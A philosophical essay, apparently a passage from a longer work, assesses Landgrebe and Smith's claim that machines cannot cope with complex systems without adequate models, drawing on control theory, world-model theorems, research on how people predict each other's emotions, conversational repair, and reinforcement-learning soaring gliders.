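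Their definition, which Simon quotes from the book, settles part of this dispute. An adequate model can be almost exact, with errors too small for experiments to measure, or approximate, with errors that don't affect whether the requirements are met. An approximate model is imperfect, so Rapaport is wrong about what "adequate" means.

He is right, though, about how they sometimes use it. He quotes a passage on self-driving cars in which they ask for "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which no human driver offers. If a car has to be as safe as a human driver, then what matters, as Rapaport says, is the total number of serious accidents, even if some are of a new kind. The statement that inexact predictions are insufficient is also hard to reconcile with the definition, since inexact predictions are sufficient whenever their errors don't matter. In these passages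 Landgrebe and Smith set the requirement well above the human level, whether or not they would call it perfection.

"At any level of exactness" is too strong, because Landgrebe and Smith's own example of a partial emulation, the weather forecast, has some level of exactness. They need to claim only that every obtainable model falls short of the human level. Rapaport quotes the reason they give in the book, which is that an approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. This is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts, but how much it matters for coping depends on how far ahead a task requires one to predict.

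The definition also risks making Landgrebe and Smith's argument circular. Suppose that somebody builds a program that deals with people as well as people do. The model used to build it would meet the requirement and so be adequate by definition, whatever it was a model of. To say that no model is adequate for this requirement is then just to say that nobody can build such a program, which is what they set out to prove. They can avoid the circle by insisting that the model must be a model of the people the program deals with. The unpredictability of people is then a real reason to think that there is no such model. But they would need (2′) again to conclude that the machine must fail without one.

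Simon overlooks the same feature of the definition. He assumes that anyone with adequate models would have an astonishing degree of control over nature, but a model adequate for deciding what to pack gives nobody control over the weather. If the requirement is human-level performance, people do perform as well as someone with adequate models, and the first half of his dilemma fails. Landgrebe and Smith could have said this instead of agreeing with him. It would not have saved the Coping Argument, because premise 1 would then mean that no computation can produce human-level performance, and nobody who thinks the brain is a computer would grant that.

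Whether coping takes a model therefore depends on how well one has to cope:

| What "cope" means | Do people cope in this sense? | Does it take an adequate and synoptic model of the surroundings? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing as well as someone whose models give near-complete control | No | Yes, or something equivalent |
| Never making a mistake | No | Presumably, and a far more accurate one than anybody has |
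| Doing about as well as people do (the standard in the definition of AGI) | Yes, by definition | Not for people; for machines, nobody has shown that it does |
| Managing a modest task, such as staying dry | Usually | No, an umbrella is enough |

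## How much of a model successful control needs

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith say that people cope with complex systems without complete models. This could mean that people cope with a rough, partial model, which would be a counterexample to (1), the impossibility premise, if the model is good enough for the task. It could also mean that people cope with no model at all, which would be a counterexample to (2), the modelling requirement.

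Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system in a desired condition, helps separate these cases because it includes theorems about what a controller must have. Engineers already assume that a model can be partial. In robotics and machine learning, a "world model" is the part of a program that predicts what its surroundings will do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

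### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The oldest of these results comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. His law of requisite variety, from the 1950s, limits what a controller can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose a heater has three settings, the house faces twelve kinds of weather, and at any one setting each kind of weather produces a different room temperature. Each setting can then produce a given temperature, such as 20 degrees, in at most one kind of weather, so the three settings together can produce it in at most three. The twelve kinds of weather must therefore lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different temperatures, no matter how the heater is used.

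Write D for the disturbance, R for the response, Z for the outcome and H for entropy, a measure of how much a quantity varies. On the same assumption, the law becomes

H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

A controller can reduce the variation in the outcome by no more than the variation in its own responses.

Weather and the moods of Anna's brother Ben each come in far more than twelve kinds. No person or machine has enough responses to cancel every disturbance from a complex system. But people seldom need to, because the assumption behind the law often fails for the outcomes they care about. For example, an umbrella keeps its owner dry in both a drizzle and a downpour. The law also doesn't specify what a controller must know to choose the right response.

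### What Conant and Ashby proved

Ashby returned to that question with the engineer Roger Conant. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" for anyone who wants to control a system. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents their result as a stronger version of requisite variety, in which a regulator needs both enough responses and a representation of the system.

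In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system takes states S with fixed probabilities. At an airport, for example, S might include the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. The regulator (the control tower) chooses a response R to each state, perhaps partly at random, and S and R together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy H(Z).

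The proof is short. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes answers the same state with two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shift a little probability towards the response whose outcome is already the more common one overall. The outcomes become more unequal in frequency, so the entropy falls. But the regulator was supposed to be optimal already, which is a contradiction. In any given state, then, all the responses that an optimal regulator uses lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the rest without loss. This leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state:

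h: S → R.

Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system, because h maps the system's states to the regulator's responses.

The title is much stronger than the theorem, which covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators and not regulators that are merely good. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other optimal regulators may do equally well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. As Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, the rule h may even prescribe the same response in every state, and it is hard to see what such a rule would model. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a heater that held the room at 45 degrees all year would count as perfectly successful.

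For Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the important gap is between h and a synoptic model. "If a plane is low on fuel, let it land first" is part of a rule of the form h, but nobody could use it to predict when the next plane will run low, let alone to emulate an airport. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, accepts the slogan and adds that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense. If that counts as a model, the modelling requirement is easy to meet, and the impossibility premise does not rule out meeting it.

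Conant and Ashby also discuss regulators that wait for an error and then correct it, which they consider inferior because some variation always remains. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools, but the blood has to cool first. If someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, however, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. Error correction needs no weather forecast, and the variation it leaves is a fault only if the task requires perfection, which the human standard in the definition of AGI does not.

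A theorem from the mid-1970s, the internal model principle, comes closer to requiring a real model. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller can regulate perfectly against a class of disturbances only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate them. For example, cruise control can hold a car's speed exactly on a long, even slope by adding up its past errors. The running total stays constant once the error reaches zero, just as the pull of the slope stays constant. But this "copy" of the disturbance is a single stored number, and the cruise control needs it only because it must hold the speed exactly.

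In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues found a way to make the slogan true of every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within a "good set" of conditions forever. An observer can then assign each of the agent's internal states a belief that the environment is in one of the conditions compatible with continued success. Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives new sensory information.

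The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always "the door is where it should be, and will stay there". A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. On their account, the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent. An engineer could not take such a model out of the doorstop and use it to emulate a door.

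### The Watt governor

In 1788 James Watt fitted his steam engine with a device that kept the engine's speed steady when the fire burned unevenly or the load changed. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science in 1995. According to Tonneau, van Gelder used it as an example of a machine without representations and suggested that cognition is more like such a dynamical system than a digital computer. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, and van Gelder argued that we can explain how the device works without treating one as a symbol of the other. Opponents reply that the angle stands in for the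 speed, since the valve responds to the speed only through the arms. Baltieri (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described the governor in the language of Bayesian inference, as if it were making predictions.

The governor is a counterexample to (2′), the modelling requirement narrowed to machines, whether or not the angle of its arms represents anything. At most, the angle represents the present speed of the engine. It doesn't represent the fire, the boiler or the looms that the engine drives, and nobody could build a steam engine from it. Watt didn't need a mathematical model of the governor to install one, either. James Clerk Maxwell published the equations only in 1868, when engineers wanted to know why some governors made their engines surge back and forth.

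In reply, Landgrebe and Smith could restrict (2′) to complex systems. Working engines are among their standard examples of logic systems, and *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* observes that the governor would count as one too. Controlling one quantity in a predictable machine is also much easier than minding a child. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computational and dynamical models of mind*, argued that the governor is a poor model for cognition in general. It is better to treat the governor as an illustration of feedback control and look elsewhere for evidence about harder tasks.

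### Theorems about general agents

A governor has one goal, but an AGI would have to pursue many. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind concern more general agents like this, and they support the modelling requirement much better than the good regulator theorem does.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible. Someone then alters the environment by fixing the value of one variable, shifting another or adding noise. They prove that if the agent's regret stays small under all mixtures of such changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, which specifies what influences what and how strongly. With zero regret the model is exact,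 and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

A barometer illustrates why the changes matter. Someone who has noticed only that low readings go with rain will make good decisions until a child starts playing with the needle. To keep making good decisions whatever anyone does to the barometer or the weather, they need to know that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round.

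The theorem assumes that each variable has a finite number of possible values and that the agent's decision affects the score without changing the environment, as in weather forecasting but not driving. According to its title, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to "mediated" tasks, in which decisions do change the environment. Richens and Everitt also leave out changes that introduce new variables, the kind Landgrebe and Smith emphasise when they say that complex systems gain and lose elements.

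The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents that act repeatedly and plan ahead. The environment has a finite set of states, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal may be a chain of up to n subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such chains. For every such goal, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve, where δ is a failure rate relative to that best.

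From such an agent's choices alone, anyone can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door that opens with probability P at each push. The robot is told either to press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in a hundred pushes, or to press a red button and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result, so it presses red when k is small and green when k is large. If it switches at about k = 30, the door opens about 30% of the time. The robot may never have stored that number, but its behaviour depends on it.

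Suppose P is one half and δ is 0.1, which means the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If it can handle goals with 101 steps, the error in its encoded probability is at most about 0.075. With 10,001 steps, the limit is about 0.0075. Even if the agent succeeds only half as often as the best one (δ = 0.5), handling 101 steps requires it to have encoded the probability to within 0.1. So even a quite unreliable agent needs a good model if it can handle goals with many steps.

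But for a rare event, with P at one in a thousand, an agent with δ = 0.1 and 101 steps may be wrong by about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. It could treat the event as impossible and still be within the theorem's error bound. Landgrebe and Smith worry about such events in the case of self-driving cars, and the theorem does not show that an agent must learn about them to be capable.

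Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not have learned any of the probabilities. They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals.

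Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose partly at random and for agents that cannot see the whole state, as long as δ is below one half. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, each a choice between only two chains, are enough for agents that do not choose at random.

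Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of the extension to hidden states. The goals in this extension concern the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. People often have goals of both kinds. Anna wants Ben to be happy, but during a family dinner she may settle for his looking happy, which requires her to know less about him.

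### Controlling chaos with three numbers

None of these theorems shows how little knowledge may be enough in a system that nobody can predict for long. A standard example of chaos does. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, such as the size of an insect population as a fraction of its maximum, and let the next value be

x′ = r x(1 − x), with r = 3.9.

If two starting values differ by a millionth and one of them is 0.2, the gap between them grows by an average factor of about 1.65 per step. After 23 steps it is roughly 0.1, which is too large for a useful forecast. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only four or five steps.

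There is one value at which the population would stay put. Setting x′ = x gives x* = 1 − 1/3.9 ≈ 0.7436. This fixed point is unstable, since the smallest deviation from it grows. Suppose, though, that a controller can make small changes Δr to r, perhaps by adjusting the food supply. Close to the fixed point,

x′ − x* ≈ −1.9 (x − x*) + 0.1907 Δr.

The first coefficient, r(1 − 2x*), is the slope of the next value with respect to x. The second, x*(1 − x*), is its slope with respect to r. The right-hand side is zero if

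Δr = (1.9 / 0.1907)(x − x*) ≈ 9.97 (x − x*).

So the controller measures x, multiplies its deviation from the fixed point by 9.97 and changes r by the result. If x starts 0.01 too high, then without control the size of the deviation grows to 0.019, 0.035 and 0.072 over the next three steps. With control, it shrinks to 0.0009, then to 0.000007, then to less than a billionth. The controller uses only the fixed point and the two slopes. These don't describe what happens at x = 0.2 and aren't enough to predict an uncontrolled population 23 steps ahead.

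Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) introduced the method in *Controlling Chaos*. They assumed that the system's equations are unknown and showed how to estimate the fixed point and the local slopes from a series of measurements. The controller does nothing until the system comes close to the fixed point. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with the same map at r = 3.8. They calculate that in maps like this one, halving the largest permitted change in r doubles the average wait. Random noise can push the system away again, and the controller then has to wait for it to return. Boccaletti and colleagues list laboratory successes with a magnetoelastic ribbon, lasers and chemical reactions, and report experiments on a rabbit's heart and a slice of brain tissue.

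Landgrebe and Smith count a system as complex if it has any one of the seven properties, so a chaotic ribbon is complex. A machine can cope with it, in the modest sense of holding it near a chosen motion. If three numbers measured near a fixed point are not an adequate and synoptic model of the ribbon, then (2′) is false even when restricted to complex systems. If they are such a model, because an engineer can build a working controller from them, then a complex system has an adequate and synoptic model and (1) is false.

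Defenders can fairly reply that the map always follows the same law and x always stays between 0 and 1, whereas Landgrebe and Smith deny that organisms have a fixed law or a fixed set of possible states. A child may learn a new word or make a friend, and no list of states drawn up beforehand would include everything that follows. The method also depends on ergodicity, because the controller has to wait until the system returns to the neighbourhood of the fixed point. By their account organisms are non-ergodic, so the wait might never end. The experiments on heart and brain tissue do not answer this objection, because a piece of tissue in a laboratory is exposed to much more regular conditions than an animal is.

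The example therefore shows that a machine can sometimes control a chaotic system that nobody can predict for long. It doesn't show that a machine could cope with a system that has all seven properties. A controller can measure its slopes again if they drift slowly, and Conant and Ashby similarly allowed the regulator's rule to change as the system's statistics change. The method fails if the law changes faster than anyone can measure it, but an animal that has to learn from experience how its actions affect its surroundings would have the same difficulty.

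### What each side gains from the theorems

The 2025 theorem comes closest to proving the modelling requirement. The transition probabilities are enough to simulate the environment, so the recovered model is synoptic, and its accuracy improves with the agent's performance. If the theorem applies to people, then anyone who can carry out long plans for many different purposes has a predictive model of their surroundings, at least implicitly. Critics who say that people cope with no model at all would then be wrong, so it is safer to object that people cope with partial models.

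A proof that general agents need models would not give Landgrebe and Smith the exception for humans that they need, because Richens and colleagues state their conclusion for any agent, "natural or artificial". If the human world meets the theorem's assumptions closely enough, then capable people have models of it, including its complex systems, and these models are adequate for human-level performance. That contradicts the impossibility premise. If the human world does not meet the assumptions, because its states and probabilities keep changing, the theorem does not support (2′).

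Landgrebe and Smith can still use Richens and colleagues' claim that training a machine to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Richens and colleagues also say that an agent is not guaranteed to succeed at long tasks where learning the dynamics is infeasible. Their theorem doesn't show that a machine can learn the model it would need, so it doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith's view that no machine can learn such a model of the human world.

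The accuracy the model needs depends on n and δ, and for an AGI the relevant values are the human ones. People can carry out long plans, such as organizing a wedding, but they also forget simple errands. Nobody has measured how long a chain of subgoals people can reliably complete (n) or how far they fall short of the best possible agent (δ), so we cannot yet use the formula to work out how accurate a machine's model would have to be.

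## First test case: people dealing with other people

Landgrebe and Smith cannot object to people as a test case, since their own argument requires people to be complex. In their book they also describe human languages and societies as "complex systems of complex systems". Their 2019 argument about dialogue similarly relies on the point that each step in a conversation may depend on far more than the step before it.

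Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can interpret only by thinking back to the third. It reminds him of an experience that Mary has never heard about, which shapes his answer. The answer is coherent to Jack, but Mary could not have predicted it. They call such remarks "erratic" and compare them to the decay of a radioactive atom. The comparison goes too far, because Jack, unlike an atom, has reasons for his answer and could explain them if Mary asked.

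### Landgrebe and Smith's account of conversation

In an explanation that Rapaport reproduces, Landgrebe and Smith say that people manage conversation by drawing on a shared language, background knowledge and their own intentions. Most of this requires no model of the other person. When Anna asks her brother Ben to pass the salt, he understands her because he speaks English too, and if she says "she" at a table with one other woman, he can easily tell whom she means. Background knowledge does require Anna to have some idea of what Ben knows. If she mentions "the operation", she is counting on his having heard that their aunt is in hospital. But that is a single fact about Ben, and if she has it wrong, she will probably see it in his face.

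Landgrebe and Smith gave a fuller account of intentions in 2019. Speakers watch the listener's expressions and gestures, listen to the replies, and continually adjust what they say and even what they are trying to achieve. Someone who hears a sentence in an unknown language can still cope by gesturing or giving up the attempt to communicate. Landgrebe and Smith also say that people, unlike machines, don't necessarily have to predict their own next remark, because they decide what it will be.

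They accept that speakers may foresee how the other will react and plan ahead, and that "in many cases" speakers can predict the reaction. On this account, people predict each other a little and rely on other means for the rest, and Anna is never required to have a synoptic model of Ben.

### How well people predict each other

In 2017 the psychologists Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir tested whether people know which feelings tend to follow which. They calculated how often each feeling led to each of the others, using earlier studies in which volunteers had repeatedly reported how they felt. They then asked different people to rate how likely each transition was, such as from excitement to happiness. The ratings matched the records well above chance. For example, people who felt touchy were fairly likely to feel distressed next, and the raters expected this (Princeton University, 2017). The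 researchers concluded that such knowledge lets people predict others' feelings up to two transitions ahead with better than chance accuracy.

An invented example with two moods shows why predictions of this kind fade. Suppose that a person in a good mood has an 80% chance of being in a good mood at the next check, and that a person in a bad mood has a 40% chance. The chance that someone who starts in a good mood is in a good mood two checks later is then

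0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72,

and repeating the calculation gives the chance of a good mood at each later check:

| Mood now | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Bad | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

By the fourth check, the present mood changes the forecast by less than three percentage points, even for someone who knows the probabilities exactly. People seem to be aware that their knowledge only helps over short periods. Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021), in *How far in the future can we predict others’ affective states?*, asked 62 people to rate transitions between 37 emotions over intervals from 15 minutes to four days, and the ratings became less certain as the interval grew.

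Thornton points out in *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics* that the raters in 2017 did not know who the person was, what the situation was or what was happening to them. Anna, who has known Ben all her life, ought to do better. In *Can people accurately predict emotions in others?*, Majumdar (2020) describes a study of this advantage by Zidong Zhao, Thornton and Tamir. First-year students at Princeton rated the emotional transitions of a close friend or a new roommate, and the researchers compared the ratings with that person's own reports. Close friends were more accurate, although the roommates improved quickly. One weakness of this comparison is that if Ben wrongly believes he never stays angry for long, and has told Anna so, she will count as accurate for repeating his mistake.

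Students who predicted a friend's emotions better also tended to have closer friendships. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions*, a 2025 paper, is consistent with this. Even a rough sense of what others will feel next therefore seems to be associated with getting on well with them, though it isn't clear which causes which.

There are more exact figures for actions. Thornton and Tamir (2021), in *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, calculated how often one action follows another in film scripts, a large American survey of how people spend their day, written instructions and videos. In each of five studies, between 116 and 156 people rated transitions such as the one from running to jumping. A correlation of 1 between ratings and actual frequencies would mean that a rater had ranked all the transitions correctly,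 and 0 would mean that the ranking was unrelated to the real one. The average for individuals was between 0.13 and 0.20. In the four studies where the researchers pooled everyone's ratings, the correlation rose to between 0.34 and 0.38, about 40% to 55% of the highest value that the noise in the data allowed. People were much better at judging which actions go together than which comes first.

"Accurately" in the paper's title thus means "reliably better than chance". Even at the top of that range, a correlation of 0.20, an individual's ratings account for only about 4% of the variation in the true order (0.20 squared is 0.04). In ordinary life people have more clues, and Thornton and Tamir mention several, such as a hurried walk or a friend's habit of ordering the lentil salad. They may also know things they cannot express as a percentage. The figures therefore probably underestimate how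 well Anna can predict Ben across a dinner table, but nobody has shown by how much.

Predicting the course of a whole life is harder still. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six life outcomes for American families. All the teams had the same rich data, from a study that follows children from birth, and they could use machine learning. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. Prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique, which suggests that a better algorithm would not have helped much.

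Landgrebe and Smith can fairly cite this result to support the impossibility premise. But it also shows that coping depends little on long-range prediction. A teacher can teach one of these children to read without knowing how the child's life will turn out.

### Asking, correcting and following rules

When a prediction fails in conversation, people can usually fix the problem at once, which linguists call repair. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded families and friends chatting in twelve languages, including Mandarin, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they counted 2,053 times when someone signalled a problem with what another person had just said, or about one every 1.4 minutes. In 95% of cases, the next signal came within 4.13 minutes.

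In all twelve languages, people signal trouble in the same three main ways. They say something like "Huh?", they ask about one part of the remark ("Who?"), or they offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tend to choose the most specific signal they can. This saves effort, because a speaker who hears "Who?" knows that the listener caught the rest of the sentence and needs only a name. On average, the signal and the answer together are about as long as the remark they repair.

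Some of these problems have nothing to do with understanding or prediction. "Huh?" and similar signals made up an estimated 39% of the total in good conditions but 78% when noise had interfered with the speaker's words. The count also leaves out every misunderstanding that nobody noticed. The rate of one problem every 1.4 minutes therefore doesn't measure how often people mispredict each other. The recordings do show that conversation often breaks down even between people who know each other well, and that they repair it with little effort. Landgrebe and Smith demanded in 2019 that a machine's predictions stay highly accurate throughout a dialogue, so that its human partner never has to make a special effort. People's predictions don't stay that accurate either, though the effort they require of each other is at least familiar.

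Repair resembles the error-correcting regulators that Conant and Ashby considered inferior, because it begins only after something has gone wrong. Unlike a thermostat, it needs help from the other person. Dingemanse and colleagues argue that it relies on people's ability to keep track of what others know and understand, and on their willingness to interrupt what they are doing to help. Without that willingness, a repair may fail. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, a 2025 study of the online forum, users often begin a repair that nobody completes.

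Rules and roles reduce the need for prediction. A bus passenger doesn't know whether the driver is in debt, but she knows he will pull over at the next stop if she rings the bell. People can also make themselves predictable on purpose. If Ben promises to be at the station at six, Anna no longer has to work out where he is likely to be from his character and recent moods. Landgrebe and Smith observe that people sometimes sit down to talk specifically to align their intentions.

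### Whether the test is fair

Anna comforting Ben on the evening after he has lost his job is a fairer test case than the bus passenger. The passenger relies on the regular part of a complex system, and a defender of the arguments could say that timetables and traffic rules make the driver behave almost like a logic system. Anna has no rule for what to say, and Ben may want sympathy one minute and to be left alone the next. She watches him, says something, sees that it was wrong, and tries something else.

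Landgrebe and Smith do not dispute that people succeed at this sort of thing. Discussing how hard it is to understand language, they ask, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, "How, then do we succeed in the task?" They don't think the success is perfect. Their 2019 paper lists misunderstandings, mistaken uses of language and even drunken slurring among the human reactions that a machine with real dialogue ability would have to be capable of. So both sides can agree that people usually manage to make themselves understood, to comfort and persuade each other and to work together. The objection depends only on that. The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that people can foresee how a marriage or a career will go, and human-level performance doesn't require such foresight.

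The test also requires that people lack adequate and synoptic models of each other. They plainly lack synoptic models, at least any they could give to an engineer, but it is debatable whether they have adequate ones.

### Whether people have adequate models of each other

A defender of Landgrebe and Smith might say that people do have adequate models of one another, because adequacy depends on the task. Anna doesn't need to forecast her brother Ben's life to comfort him, so her rough idea of him may be enough. Thornton and Tamir also say that people have "mental models" of how others feel and act. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that thinking has to be partial to work, because anyone who considered everything would be too overwhelmed to act. If so, Anna's model can leave out most of Ben without being defective.

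This is a reasonable description of what people do, but Landgrebe and Smith cannot accept it without giving up part of their argument. It means that someone has a model of a complex system that is adequate for exactly the level of performance the definition of AGI demands. If the model is also synoptic, the impossibility premise is false; otherwise, the modelling requirement is false.

Landgrebe and Smith could answer that Anna's idea of Ben is not a model because she has never put it into symbols, but some of what people know about each other is easy to put into symbols. The ratings that Thornton and Tamir collected are a table of probabilities, which anyone can use to calculate the chance of one feeling following another two steps later, as in the example of the two moods. The table uses only the present feeling and nothing before it, and Landgrebe and Smith say that tables of this type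 cannot fit human behaviour. They are right that this is a crude picture of a person, yet it predicts better than chance. It therefore meets the definition of an adequate model that they gave in 2019: a scientific model that can describe, explain or predict phenomena, with predictions of varying accuracy.

Nobody could get through an evening with Ben using only such a table. A better reply from defenders is that a rough model is enough for Anna only because she also shares a language with Ben, can ask herself how she would feel in his place, and has decades of experience of being comforted and comforting others. A machine with the same rough model and none of these advantages might not cope.

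That may be true, but it moves the difficulty from Ben to Anna. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's argument involves two complex systems, a human being and the world they have to act in. Ben is part of the world that Anna, or a machine in her place, has to deal with. His unpredictability was supposed to explain why the machine would fail. If a rough model of him is good enough, the machine would fail only because it lacked Anna's other abilities. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show that engineers cannot provide those abilities, by modelling her brain or in any other way.

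## Second test case: animals in turbulent air and changing surroundings

Turbulence, the irregular swirling of air or water, is one of Landgrebe and Smith's examples of a complex system, and many animals spend their lives in it. Rapaport quotes their book as saying that turbulence "cannot be modelled in a way that allows the computation of its flows", even though it is one of the "very simplest sorts of complex systems". In a footnote to the foreword, Landgrebe and Smith write that two papers by Kolmogorov raised hopes in 1941 of understanding at least turbulence mathematically, but that these hopes came to nothing.

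They also say that no machine will reach the general cognitive performance of a crow, and in 2024 they added that nobody can model even a foraging parrot, which can master a new situation without trial and error. But crows fly in turbulent air without computing its flows. If coping with a system required an adequate and synoptic model of it, as claim (2) states, crows would be unable to do this.

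Landgrebe and Smith do not apply (2) to living things, so the example of birds alone refutes only a claim that Landgrebe and Smith would reject. Machines that fly in the same air are a test of (2′), which limits the requirement to machines.

Physicists have known the equations for moving air, the Navier–Stokes equations, since the nineteenth century, but they are hard to solve for real air, where swirls a kilometre wide break up into smaller and smaller ones. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) reports that an AI system has proved that solutions can become infinite within a finite time even when the outside force is smooth, and says the practical implications are hard to predict. The proof is a major result in mathematics, but it does not provide a way to forecast gusts.

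### How birds soar

On a sunny day the ground warms the air above it, and the air rises in columns called thermals. A vulture or stork circles inside a thermal to gain height, then glides down to the next one, which uses much less energy than flapping. The bird cannot know in advance where the thermals will be or how strong they will be, and they shift within minutes. Inside a thermal, eddies lasting a few seconds can hide the lift or give a false impression of it.

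Glider pilots report that birds find and follow thermals more accurately than humans with modern instruments. Nobody knows which cues the birds use. *From Random Walks to Thermal Rides* (2026) cites GPS studies in which adult birds of prey outperform juveniles in difficult thermals, which suggests that birds improve with practice.

### A glider in a box of simulated air

In *Learning to soar in turbulent environments*, Reddy, Celani and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated glider to find useful cues. They computed the flow of air in a cube one kilometre wide with a hot floor and a cold ceiling. Some turbulent flows can therefore be computed, contrary to the book's unqualified claim, but this one was much less turbulent than the atmosphere. The Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly heating drives the air, was 10⁸ in the cube. In the atmosphere it can reach 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰, at least ten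 million times higher.

Every second, the glider could change how steeply it banked and how far its nose pointed above the oncoming air. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats actions that have led to high rewards. For each situation s and action a, it kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect, and updated it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + βQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

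Here r is the reward just received, which depended on the upward speed and acceleration of the air. The next situation and action are s′ and a′, and β sets how much later rewards count. The expression in square brackets is the error, the difference between the new estimate of total reward and the previous one. The learning rate η sets how much of the error each update corrects. The rule does not describe the air or the glider.

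Reddy and colleagues compared four cues: the vertical speed of the air, its vertical acceleration along the glider's path, the difference in vertical wind between the two wingtips, and temperature. The best pair was acceleration and the wingtip difference, while temperature barely helped. Acceleration shows whether the lift is getting stronger ahead, and the wingtip difference shows which side has stronger lift.

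Performance levelled off after about 250 trials of two and a half minutes each, or roughly ten hours of flight. The trained gliders climbed in spirals, as birds do, and almost never hit the ground. In stronger turbulence they learned to turn more gently and ignore small fluctuations. Their results were still erratic. When the wind fluctuated about as fast as the glider flew, the spread in final height was as large as the height itself.

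### The same task in the real sky

Two years later, in *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*, Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues reported on a real glider with a two-metre wingspan. It used the two best cues from the simulation and classed each as high, neutral or low. With five possible bank angles, that made 3 × 3 × 5 = 45 situations. In each, the glider could bank 15 degrees further to either side or keep its current bank angle.

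The researchers gathered flight records on 15 days, and on 12 of them the glider chose its actions at random. From the pooled records they calculated the best action for each of the 45 situations. One flight with the finished strategy lasted about 12 minutes and reached the height of low clouds. In three-minute trials over five days, they compared 49 flights using the strategy with 37 in which the glider steered at random. The median climb rate was 0.35 metres per second higher with the strategy, or 63 metres over three minutes. They left out trials with little rising air. Random steering is a low standard, so the result shows that the glider had learned something useful but not how close its performance came to a bird's.

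The experiment also bears on Landgrebe and Smith's statistical argument that good performance in training does not guarantee good performance on later cases from a different distribution. Reddy and colleagues point out that the distribution of their samples changed from day to day, and they adjusted for this only by scaling each day's readings to that day's variability. The strategy still worked on average, though, like a vulture's, it came with no guarantee.

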